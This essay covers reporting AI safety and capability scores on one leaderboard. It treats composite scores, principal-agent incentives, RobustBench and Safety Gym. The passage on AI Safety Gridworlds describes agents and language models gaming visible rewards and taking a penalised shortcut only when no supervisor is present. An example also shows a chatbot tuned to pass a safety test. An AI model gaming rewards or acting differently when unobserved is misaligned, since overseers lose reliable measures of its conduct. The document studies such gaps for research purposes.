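# Reporting safety and capability on one leaderboard, and the incentives it creates

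## What does it mean to report safety and capability together, and how did it begin?

Joint reporting means publishing safety scores and capability or efficiency scores for the same machine-learning systems in one table, chart or index. Capability is how well a system does its intended task, such as answering exam questions or steering a robot to a goal. Efficiency is how little time, memory and money it uses to do that task. Safety is how well it avoids harm, measured, for example, by how rarely the robot hits an obstacle or how often a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Researchers publish such tables when they propose a new method, companies publish them when they release a model, and some public websites add to them as new models come out.

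The scores come from benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, adopted by a community of researchers as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric turns a system's outputs into a number, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. A leaderboard is the public table that ranks systems by those numbers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) counts the leaderboard as a component of the benchmark, alongside the problem, the data and the metric. Most tables also include a baseline, which is the existing method or untreated system that a new method is compared with.

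With a single column of scores, ranking takes no thought. A second column forces the reader to decide how the two relate.

### Three readings of one table

Take three imaginary chatbots with invented scores.

| Chatbot | Capability (exam questions answered correctly, %) | Safety (harmful requests refused, %) | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Birch | 72 | 82 | 77 |
| Cedar | 68 | 80 | 74 |

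A reader can ignore the mean and compare the columns separately, but this settles only some of the comparisons. One system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Birch dominates Cedar because it scores higher on both. Neither Alder nor Birch dominates the other, so to choose between them the reader has to decide how many correct exam answers are worth one refused request for a bomb recipe.

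A composite score combines several scores into one with a fixed formula, so whoever chooses the formula makes the decision in advance. The last column is the simplest kind of composite, and it puts Alder first, but other weights can change the order. If *w* is the weight on capability and 1 − *w* is the weight on safety, Alder scores 90*w* + 70(1 − *w*) and Birch scores 72*w* + 82(1 − *w*). These are equal at *w* = 0.4, so Alder wins if capability gets more than 40% of the weight, and Birch wins if it gets less. Further testing of the chatbots would not show which weight is right.

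Real composites have the same problem. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard for language-processing models with five metrics: performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness to small changes such as typing errors. Their formula converts each metric into points of performance, at a rate estimated from the trade-offs among the models already on the board. It then gives half the weight to performance and splits the other half equally among the rest. On the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, one entry was a dummy that gave the same answer to every input. It scored a perfect 100 on fairness and robustness, because changing a name or a spelling never changed its answer. The dummy finished at 57.94, just ahead of FastText, a small but real classifier, at 57.39, even though FastText scored much higher on performance (53.32 against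 35.93). When Ma and colleagues shifted weight towards speed and memory, FastText rose from last of seven to third. They let every visitor change the weights, which is probably the most honest way to present a composite score.

One can also apply a safety limit first and then compare the performance of the systems that meet it. With a limit of 80, Alder is excluded and Birch ranks first on capability. With a limit of 70, Alder qualifies and ranks first, and with a limit of 85, no system qualifies. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this approach as the standard for agents that learn by trial and error. The value judgment is now in the choice of limit instead of the choice of weight, which at least makes it easier to see.

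All of this assumes that the scores measure what they appear to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Suppose Cedar's developer trains it to refuse anything that resembles the published test requests. Its safety score rises from 80 to 95, but users who phrase a harmful request differently still get an answer. Cedar's mean is now 81.5, the best in the table, and Birch no longer dominates it. Birch still ranks first under the safety-limit reading, because both chatbots clear the limit and points above it don't count. For the same reason, that reading gives developers no motive to make a chatbot much safer than the limit requires. The retrained Cedar may also refuse harmless questions that resemble the test requests, which researchers call over-refusal, and neither column would show this.

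### From shared test sets to safety scores

Competition on shared tests predates concern with AI safety. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace it to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded grand promises about machine translation and vision but could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what was later called the Common Task Framework: a concrete problem, public data for building a system, and unseen data for scoring it. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation were the first to use it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also credits David Aha, then a graduate student, who put datasets online in the UCI repository so that anyone could reuse them as benchmarks. A competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ran from 2010 to 2017 and became the showcase for deep learning. By then, a new method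 drew attention largely by beating the best published score. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this norm the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they borrow from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

The score was nearly always accuracy or something close to it. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues that language-processing leaderboards had produced more accurate models at the expense of fairness, efficiency and robustness. Safety researchers had already reasoned that if shared tests had sped up progress in image recognition, they might do the same for safety.

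*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to report the two together. It dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Leike and colleagues built a set of grid worlds, each at most ten cells by ten, and gave each world two scoring rules. The agent sees and learns from the reward function. The performance function, which is hidden from the agent, captures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a world a robustness problem if the two functions are identical, because the agent only has to cope with some added difficulty. If the functions differ, they call it a specification problem, because the visible reward leaves out something that matters.

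In the boat race world, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want it to complete laps, and the hidden function counts net progress around the track, but the agent can earn just as much reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. In another world, a short cut crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The agent receives the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden function applies it every time. Leike and colleagues trained two then-standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to move back and forth on the boat track and to take the short cut when the supervisor was away. They achieved high reward and low hidden performance in four of the specification worlds, roughly as expected, since neither algorithm had a way to detect that its reward was incomplete. The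 experiment shows that the gap between the two scores is real and easy to produce, but gives little evidence of how large it would be elsewhere.

The hidden score combines safety and task performance, using fixed point values. In one environment, where the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner, doing so loses 10 points, reaching the goal earns 50, and every step loses 1. An agent that harmlessly bumps into a wall for all 100 steps therefore scores far below one that pushes the box into a corner and reaches the goal. Leike and colleagues knew this was counterintuitive, but chose it so that the hidden function could represent everything the designer wants. They also warned that tuning agents to the suite's performance functions would not count as progress, and hoped that a successor might one day host safety competitions.

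The design is still useful. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt the worlds as text and gave them to four language models without explaining the objective. In the supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden measure. When they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap widened. Hidden scores can also mislead. A version of the Qwen3 model did very well in a world that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for an object to collect.

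For language models, the decisive step was HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core tasks, such as answering questions and summarising news. They tried to measure seven things on each task: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They managed 98 of the 112 combinations of task and metric. Earlier benchmarks had usually measured toxicity or bias on separate datasets, if they covered them at all. The team used the same tasks for every metric to keep the others from becoming "second-class citizens to accuracy".

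HELM reports its results in separate columns, arguing that no formula for combining them into one number could suit every user. It also expects that one model will almost never match or beat another in every column. The results support keeping the columns separate, since even the harm-related ones ranked models differently. In head-to-head comparisons, T0++ was the most toxic model but among the three least gender-biased. Robustness and fairness, however, tracked accuracy closely across the models.

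*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) was a slimmer benchmark that covered only capabilities. It dropped the original's robustness and fairness tests because the simple versions used there had tracked accuracy so closely, and it left safety to a separate benchmark. This was a sensible way to save computing time, but it meant that the best-known attempt to put everything in one table had split it up again within about thirteen months. The project now has little prospect of bringing safety and capability back together, since the framework went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page.

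Laboratories had meanwhile begun to publish their own safety tables in the reports that accompany new models, but coverage was patchy. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for results from developers or the tests' creators for 24 prominent models on five public safety tests. Of the 120 possible results, they found 17 that were complete and current, and 13 of the models had none, even for an earlier version. Capability results were fairly standardised by comparison, so a reader in 2024 could usually compare two companies' models on exam questions but often not on safety.

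### What people expect from a joint table

The people who built these tables hoped to change behaviour with them. The argument is that if a table shows safety next to accuracy, customers can choose the safer model and everyone can see when a developer neglects safety. The table also shows the alignment tax, which is the performance, speed or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. Ma and colleagues wrote that they wanted to encourage fairer and less wasteful models, and they included a fairness metric they considered crude because they thought it was better than none. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* proposes only that leaderboards require the relevant statistics and let users weigh them.

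The opposing expectation is that joint tables will steer work towards safety that is easy to score and doesn't reduce capability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports the researchers Koch and Peterson's view that benchmarks favour goals with immediate, quantitative tests, and that refining a proven method is the least risky choice when publication depends on record scores. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds that luck plays a part, because a method has to suit the tests a community happens to have accepted before its other merits count.

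The safety benchmarks give the pessimists some support. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability (understanding a system's inner workings) and the problem of supervising systems at scale because both were hard to express as a gridworld. Liang and colleagues included only what they could measure from a model's outputs, without access to its internals or knowledge of its surroundings, which ruled out interpretability, security and human oversight. Both teams openly acknowledged these omissions, which are good evidence about what ends up in a table but much weaker evidence about what researchers then choose to build.

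Which expectation fits may depend on how people read the table. Suppose Alder, with 90 for capability and 70 for safety, is the baseline. One team finds a method that adds 10 points of safety but loses 5 of capability, giving 85 and 80. Another adds 3 points of safety without losing any capability, giving 90 and 73. A reviewer who wants a new method to be no worse than its baseline on either score, and better on at least one, will accept only the second. The first has the higher equal-weight mean, 82.5 to 81.5. If the table requires a safety score of at least 80, the first method makes Alder the winner, while the second leaves it disqualified.

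## Why would a table of scores change what researchers build?

A score influences what researchers do when something they want depends on it, such as a conference acceptance, a job or a grant. Any time they spend raising the score is taken from other work. Economists have studied this problem in ordinary employment, and the standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their opening example was a proposal to pay schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought that teachers would work harder, while opponents thought that they would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, so that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

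### One researcher, two kinds of work

In their model, an employer wants several things done, and an employee decides how much effort to put into each, at a personal cost. The employer can't observe effort directly and has only imperfect measures of the results, and none for some tasks. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The employee chooses the levels of effort that maximize pay minus the personal cost and an allowance for risk, since noisy measures make pay uncertain. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy working up to a point, so a teacher in their model will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it. Most earlier models assumed that people do no work without a bonus.

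A small example with invented numbers shows what a bonus can do. A researcher divides effort between scored work, *e*₁, which raises a number on a leaderboard, and unscored safety work, *e*₂, such as looking for failures that no benchmark covers. Each unit of scored work earns a reward *b*. A unit of unscored work earns nothing, but the researcher cares about it and gets satisfaction worth 0.6. The cost of effort is

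½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + γ*e*₁*e*₂, with γ = 0.5.

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of a task costs more than the one before. The last term means that work on one task makes the other more costly, because both draw on the same limited time and attention. The researcher therefore maximises

*b*·*e*₁ + 0.6*e*₂ − ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) − 0.5*e*₁*e*₂.

At the best choice, one more sliver of either task costs exactly what it brings in, which gives two equations:

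*e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂ = *b*

0.5*e*₁ + *e*₂ = 0.6

Their solution is *e*₁ = (*b* − 0.3)/0.75 and *e*₂ = (0.6 − 0.5*b*)/0.75, as long as neither comes out negative.

| Reward for scored work | Scored work | Unscored safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

When the reward rises from 1.0 to 1.2, unscored work falls from about 0.13 to zero, even though the researcher cares about safety as much as before. With 1.2 units of scored work already scheduled, the first bit of unscored work adds a burden of 0.6 per unit, which equals the satisfaction it brings.

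An employer who values both tasks should therefore pay a smaller bonus for scored work. If risk plays no part, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus of *B*₁ − 0.5*B*₂ in this example, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a unit of scored and unscored work is worth to the employer. If each is worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. They also describe a homeowner who hires a building contractor. Nobody can measure the contractor's courtesy and attention to detail, but the job is worthless to the homeowner without them. The best contract is then a flat fee, with no bonus for finishing on time.

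Adding a safety column to the leaderboard means that some safety work earns a reward too. We can split safety work into a part that a benchmark can test and a part that it can't, each worth 0.6 in satisfaction, with every pair of tasks competing for attention as before. With a reward of 1.0 for capability alone, the researcher puts 0.9 units into capability and 0.1 into each kind of safety work. If the new column adds a reward of 0.2 for testable safety work, capability work falls to 0.8, testable safety work rises to 0.4, and untestable safety work falls to zero. The people who hoped that joint tables would encourage safety are right, since total safety work has doubled, but so are those who feared that the tables would favour whatever is easy to score.

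### When the model fails

These results depend on γ being positive. If the two tasks in the first example don't compete (γ = 0), unscored work stays at 0.6 whatever the reward. If scored work makes unscored work easier, the effect reverses. With γ = −0.5, the same rise in the reward lifts unscored work from about 1.47 to 1.60. This could happen if a team builds software to run a benchmark and can then use it to look for failures outside the benchmark. The sign of γ is an empirical question, and it may well differ between kinds of safety work.

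It also matters that one person does both jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't pull effort away from the others. A laboratory could do the same with a safety team that has no responsibility for leaderboard results, although that team would still compete with others for staff and computing time.

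In the model, the employer sets the bonus deliberately and the employee doesn't choose the measures. The reward for a place on an AI leaderboard depends on reviewers, employers, investors and customers, and nobody sets it. Developers also choose which scores to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) counts 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. With so many benchmarks available, a developer can look for ones that make its existing work look good, and any single table has less influence over what it does next.

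Finally, a score can improve without the work improving. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

### Evidence from rankings and benchmarks

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found several of these reactions in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they interviewed deans, other administrators and faculty. Schools had moved money towards things that raised their rank, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Staff had changed how they spent their time, and some schools had gamed the figures, for example by moving students with weaker test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking didn't count. Many of those who made these changes thought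 the ranking was a poor measure of a law school. They went along with it because applicants and employers took notice of it, much as the researcher in the example gives up safety work without caring less about safety. Interviews are good evidence of how this pressure works, but weaker evidence of the size of its effects.

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the growth of competitive benchmarking in machine learning through three historical cases, the last of which is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. About 40,000 teams took part, and a public leaderboard showed their accuracy. The winners, who reached the target in 2009, had combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the full system, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy didn't justify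 the work of deploying it. Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007, so it could now see what customers watched and no longer depended on their ratings. The leaderboard didn't show how much engineering work each system would need, and the teams had no reason to limit that work. Orr and Kang chose the prize because it was particularly striking, so it shows that a leaderboard can lead to an impractical product, but not how often this happens.

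A larger study, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), examined whether benchmarks had narrowed AI research as a whole. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archival material, and used 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues to estimate how often researchers published on five approaches to AI between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began growing rapidly in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly flat and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field. Koch and Peterson attribute this shift partly to the way benchmarks reward refining a proven method.

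Benchmarks only partly explain the surge in neural network research that followed the 2012 ImageNet competition. A neural network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals there, so researchers had good reason to copy it, and its success also depended on graphics chips and ImageNet's unusual size. Before 2012, benchmarks had coexisted with a variety of methods for more than two decades. Several families of methods went in and out of fashion because they were about equally accurate, and because reviewers and theorists also cared about other qualities, such as simplicity. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a feedback loop after 2012. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled, and these networks were so hard to understand that researchers had fewer ways to judge them besides benchmarks.

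According to Koch and Peterson's history, early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of examples it learned from. Koch and Peterson argue that this gave researchers a reason to develop methods that needed little data. Tables that showed only accuracy later largely replaced the curves. If Koch and Peterson are right, reporting a second quantity helped keep researchers working on a second goal, which is directly relevant to reporting safety alongside capability.

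Scores can also change research by showing what works. In 1987 DARPA compared two speech-recognition systems, one built on hand-written rules and the other on statistics. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly that year and decisively the next, after five more teams had joined. Researchers who then switched to statistics were following evidence as well as an incentive. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* makes the general case for this kind of progress and credits benchmarks with much of the success of deep learning.

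Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined the reasons researchers give for their work. They read the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They labelled sentences with the values they expressed, and performance was the most common, appearing in 87% of the papers in the study's 2021 version, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). This fits the idea that researchers work for scores, but it can't establish the cause. Papers with record scores may attract more citations, in which case this sample would overstate how much the whole field cares about performance.

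### Robust image classifiers as a test case

The robustness of image classifiers is closer to AI safety, and researchers have reported it alongside ordinary accuracy for years. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard with two main scores. Standard accuracy is the percentage of ordinary images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a fixed limit. The leaderboard ranks classifiers by robust accuracy.

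In the main table for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. In a second table, the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes. The attacker is assumed to know everything about the classifier. Since nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images.

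Croce and colleagues also restricted which defences could enter. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to the image affect the classifier's output. They excluded classifiers that give no useful gradient, have a random element, or solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. Such defences often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool, and no standard test could reliably distinguish them from defences that work. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if reliable tests appeared.

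Adversarial training, or training a classifier on attacked images, dominated the table. By 2021 the best entries were all variants of one version of it, with additions such as extra data or averaging the network's weights during training. Every model in the accompanying download library was a variation on ResNet, a standard design for image networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, later counted 186 models across the leaderboard's four attack tables, the newest from 2024, and described all of them as adversarially trained. The best robust accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 table had risen from 66.56% in 2021 to 75.28%, and the leader's standard accuracy had risen from 92.23% to 93.6%.

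The table didn't cover programs that clean up an image before classifying it, or detectors that flag a suspicious image instead of labelling it. The attack tables also left out many threats, such as stickers or patches that completely change one part of an image, shifts in colour or position, and kinds of attack the classifier hadn't been trained on. Croce and colleagues suggested several of these for future tables, but the four tables Bunzel examined still used the original two kinds of limit. The leaderboard has separate tables for naturally occurring image damage, but Croce and colleagues warned that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

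The two-column format also didn't make clear how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made robust. Bunzel found that papers on robust classifiers rarely show how accurate an ordinary classifier of the same design would be. Where an exact match was available, the robust models were on average between 4 and 14 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, depending on the table. Bunzel attributes the omission to researchers writing for the robustness community, which compares new robust models with older ones. One would expect this if researchers had come to judge models mainly by the leaderboard, although the habit may predate it.

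### Was adversarial training simply the best method?

The leaderboard's history also fits a simpler explanation, that adversarial training worked better than the alternatives. Many rival defences had failed when other researchers tested them. The developers of one defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but this fell to 18.5% under Croce and colleagues' standard attacks and to 7.4% when they repeated one of the attacks from 30 starting points. Shared tests have long exposed inflated claims. Orr and Kang describe a method for reading handwritten characters whose inventors reported 78.4% accuracy, but two other researchers got only 19.6% when they tried it on their own data in the early 1960s. Adversarial training was also well established before the leaderboard opened. Researchers were already testing new attacks on two adversarially trained models because those models had survived so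 many earlier evaluations.

This explanation probably accounts for most of the method's dominance, but it explains the narrow range of threats less convincingly. A method can be the best defence against small pixel changes even if other threats are more worth studying. Croce and colleagues started with small pixel changes because these were already the most studied threats. The leaderboard may then have helped to keep the field there, since researchers could earn a public rank for a new defence against pixel changes but not for one against patches.

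The contents of the table can't show whether it changed what researchers build. There were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples when the leaderboard held just over 120 evaluations, and work on excluded defences or threats would not appear in the table however much of it there was. A causal study would have to estimate what researchers would have built without the leaderboard. It could sort all the papers on adversarial examples by method and threat, follow each group's share before and after 2020, and compare the changes with those in a similar field that had no leaderboard. If the multitask model is right, researchers who moved into ranked work would do less on unranked threats than their earlier output suggested. Published papers would show only part of this effect, because they leave out projects that researchers abandoned or never started. Grant applications and rejected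 submissions would reveal some of those projects.

Researchers might get a better comparison if the leaderboard began to accept randomised defences on a known date, because they could see whether work on such defences increased soon afterwards. But Croce and colleagues have said they will lift that restriction only when a reliable test exists, and a reliable test would itself make these defences more attractive to study. Competition organisers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning teams to leaderboards with different columns, then asking outside experts to judge the finished systems on qualities that none of the leaderboards measured.

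## How do safe reinforcement learning papers weigh reward against harm?

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning also report safety alongside performance, and mostly agree on how. In a typical paper, they train an agent in a simulator, report the reward it earns and the harm it does, and call the result safe if the average harm stays under a fixed limit. This format owes much to Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues released in November 2019.

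### Maximising reward under a limit

Safety Gym rests on constrained reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes an action and receives two numbers, a reward for progress on the task and a cost for anything unsafe. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run from start to finish. The usual formal model, the constrained Markov decision process, asks for the policy π that solves

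maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*.

*R*(π) is the expected return, which is the average total reward per episode under policy π. *C*(π) is the expected total cost per episode, and *d* is a limit that a person chooses. In Safety Gym's experiments, any step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, so *C*(π) is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

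The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty for unsafe steps from the reward and maximise the difference. Ray and colleagues argue that a designer can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already shown how sensitive the results can be to this choice. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, it spent a very large number of steps outside the safe area, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty doesn't limit the harm done during training, even if it eventually produces a safe agent.

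Another argument for setting a limit on harm, rather than subtracting a penalty from reward, is that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering measured harm no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. That seems right for a robot that brushes against a traffic cone, but less so for one that might hit a pedestrian. The better argument is that a limit is easier to discuss, because people can argue about whether 25 unsafe steps per episode is too many, while a penalty of 5 means little until someone has trained the agent.

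Critics object that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem from the reward function to the cost function, since a designer can get either one wrong. Safety Gym deliberately includes a small example of what a cost function can leave out. Its easier navigation tasks contain a fragile vase, but the cost function does not penalize the robot for hitting it.

Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning reward functions from human judgments can also learn cost functions. They also conjecture that safety rules are easier to learn and reuse when what an agent should do is kept separate from what it shouldn't. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a rule against striking people applies to both. The reply is sensible, but they largely concede the objection, since someone still has to get the cost function right. Their experiments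 use hand-written costs throughout, so they don't test the conjecture.

### How Safety Gym scores an agent

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be given one of three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box) with a moderate or high density of hazards, which makes 18 environments. The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

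Ray and colleagues record the average return, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Some earlier researchers had compared cost curves by eye, and others had counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state. The cost rate turns that count into a figure that can be compared across training runs of different lengths.

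"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" sets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout training would have a cost rate, the share of all training steps that are unsafe, of 0.025. That still allows a lot of harm, because the Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, which would include 250,000 unsafe ones.

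Their ranking rule applies the limit first, so an agent whose final policy averages 26 unsafe steps ranks below one that averages 24, even if its return is much higher. Among agents that stay within the limit, one ranks above another only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other.

To average across environments, Ray and colleagues divide each return and cost rate by the result for PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores costs, so a normalised return of 0.5 is half of PPO's. They also calculate a violation score by dividing the agent's excess over the cost limit by PPO's excess. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps, PPO averages 125 and another agent averages 45, the second agent's violation is (45 − 25)/(125 − 25) = 0.2. Any agent within the limit scores zero, however few unsafe steps it takes.

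### Two ways to enforce a limit

Lagrangian methods use a penalty but adjust it during training. They work with the expression

*R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*),

where λ is the current penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost. It then changes λ by a small multiple of *C*(π) − *d*, never letting it fall below zero, and adjusts the policy to increase the whole expression.

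Suppose the limit is 25, λ starts at zero and the multiple is 0.01. If the first batch averages 65 unsafe steps, λ rises to 0.4 and the agent starts to learn caution. If a later batch averages 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the agent can take more risks. Because λ changes only after costs occur, the agent may swing back and forth across the limit. Achiam and colleagues saw this with a four-legged robot that had roughly kept within the limit. When it learned to run, its costs rose sharply before the penalty could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe, but could greatly reduce its return.

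Achiam and colleagues proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training, including the early ones. CPO calculates its penalty afresh at each update:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates how small changes to the neural network's parameters would affect reward and cost.
2. It treats both effects as straight lines and looks for the parameter change *x* that maximises *g*·*x*, subject to *c* + *b*·*x* ≤ 0 and ½*x*ᵀ*Hx* ≤ δ. Here *g* and *b* are the slopes of reward and cost, and *c* is the current cost minus the limit. The last condition defines a trust region, which restricts how much the policy's behaviour may change in one update, and *H* measures how sensitive that behaviour is to the parameters.
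3. If some change satisfies both conditions, CPO proposes the best one. With a single limit, an exact formula gives the answer.
4. If none does, CPO proposes a change that only reduces cost.
5. Since the straight lines are approximations, it shortens the proposed change until estimates from the sampled episodes meet the conditions.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the idealised update can exceed the limit by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)². The discount factor γ sets how much weight later costs carry, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, both common settings, the maximum excess is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee can be very loose. In their experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit, much closer than this worst case.

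### What the 18-environment table shows

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, another standard algorithm that ignores costs, along with Lagrangian versions of both and CPO. These are the averages at the end of training, from the highest return to the lowest, with three training runs per environment:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
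| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Only the two Lagrangian methods pass under this rule, if one treats their small violations as noise. Neither dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. CPO ranks below both, despite earning more than twice their return.

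This reversed the 2017 result, although Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned danger predictor that CPO had used as a safety margin in 2017, but CPO had nearly stayed within the limit without it in that paper. The benchmark is more credible because its creators published poor results for a method one of them had invented.

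A composite score gives a different picture. Suppose a reader scores each algorithm by its return minus *w* times its cost rate. TRPO gets 1.094 − 1.004*w* and CPO gets 0.784 − 0.646*w*, which are equal at *w* ≈ 0.87. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these winners:

| Weight on cost rate (*w*) | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Below 0.87 | TRPO |
| 0.87 to 1.19 | CPO |
| 1.19 to 4.55 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
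| Above 4.55 | PPO-Lagrangian |

PPO does not rank first at any value of *w*. At *w* = 1, its harm exactly cancels its usefulness, and the best choice is CPO, which fails the official test. The boundary at 4.55 is fragile because it depends on a difference of only 0.02 between the cost rates of the two Lagrangian methods.

A robot that stood still and touched nothing would score zero, since it would have no return and no cost. Once *w* exceeds about 1.25, all five algorithms score below zero, so leaving the robot switched off would be better than using any of them. PPO-Lagrangian outscores the other four only at weights in this range.

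The official rule handles this robot no better. The robot stays within the cost limit, so it ranks above CPO, and no agent with a positive cost rate can dominate it. Doggo produced a similar result. PPO learned to walk when it ignored costs, but PPO-Lagrangian passed the safety test without learning the task, with a normalised return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021 across the six Doggo environments. CPO's normalised return on Doggo was 0.552, and its violation was slightly larger than PPO's.

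### What an average can hide

An expected-cost limit applies to the average across episodes, so a single episode can far exceed it. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, a robot that behaves perfectly in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the other one in a forbidden area passes, because it averages 25, while a robot that spends 26 steps in a forbidden area in every episode fails. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the limit to every policy the agent runs during learning, but warns that this doesn't guarantee that every individual run stays within it.

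*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) introduces Circle2D, a simple set of tasks in which an agent tries to get as near as it can to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. The limit was 5 unsafe steps per episode. At one difficulty level, the final policies trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO) averaged 4.94 unsafe steps, within the limit, but the worse half of their episodes averaged 6.35.

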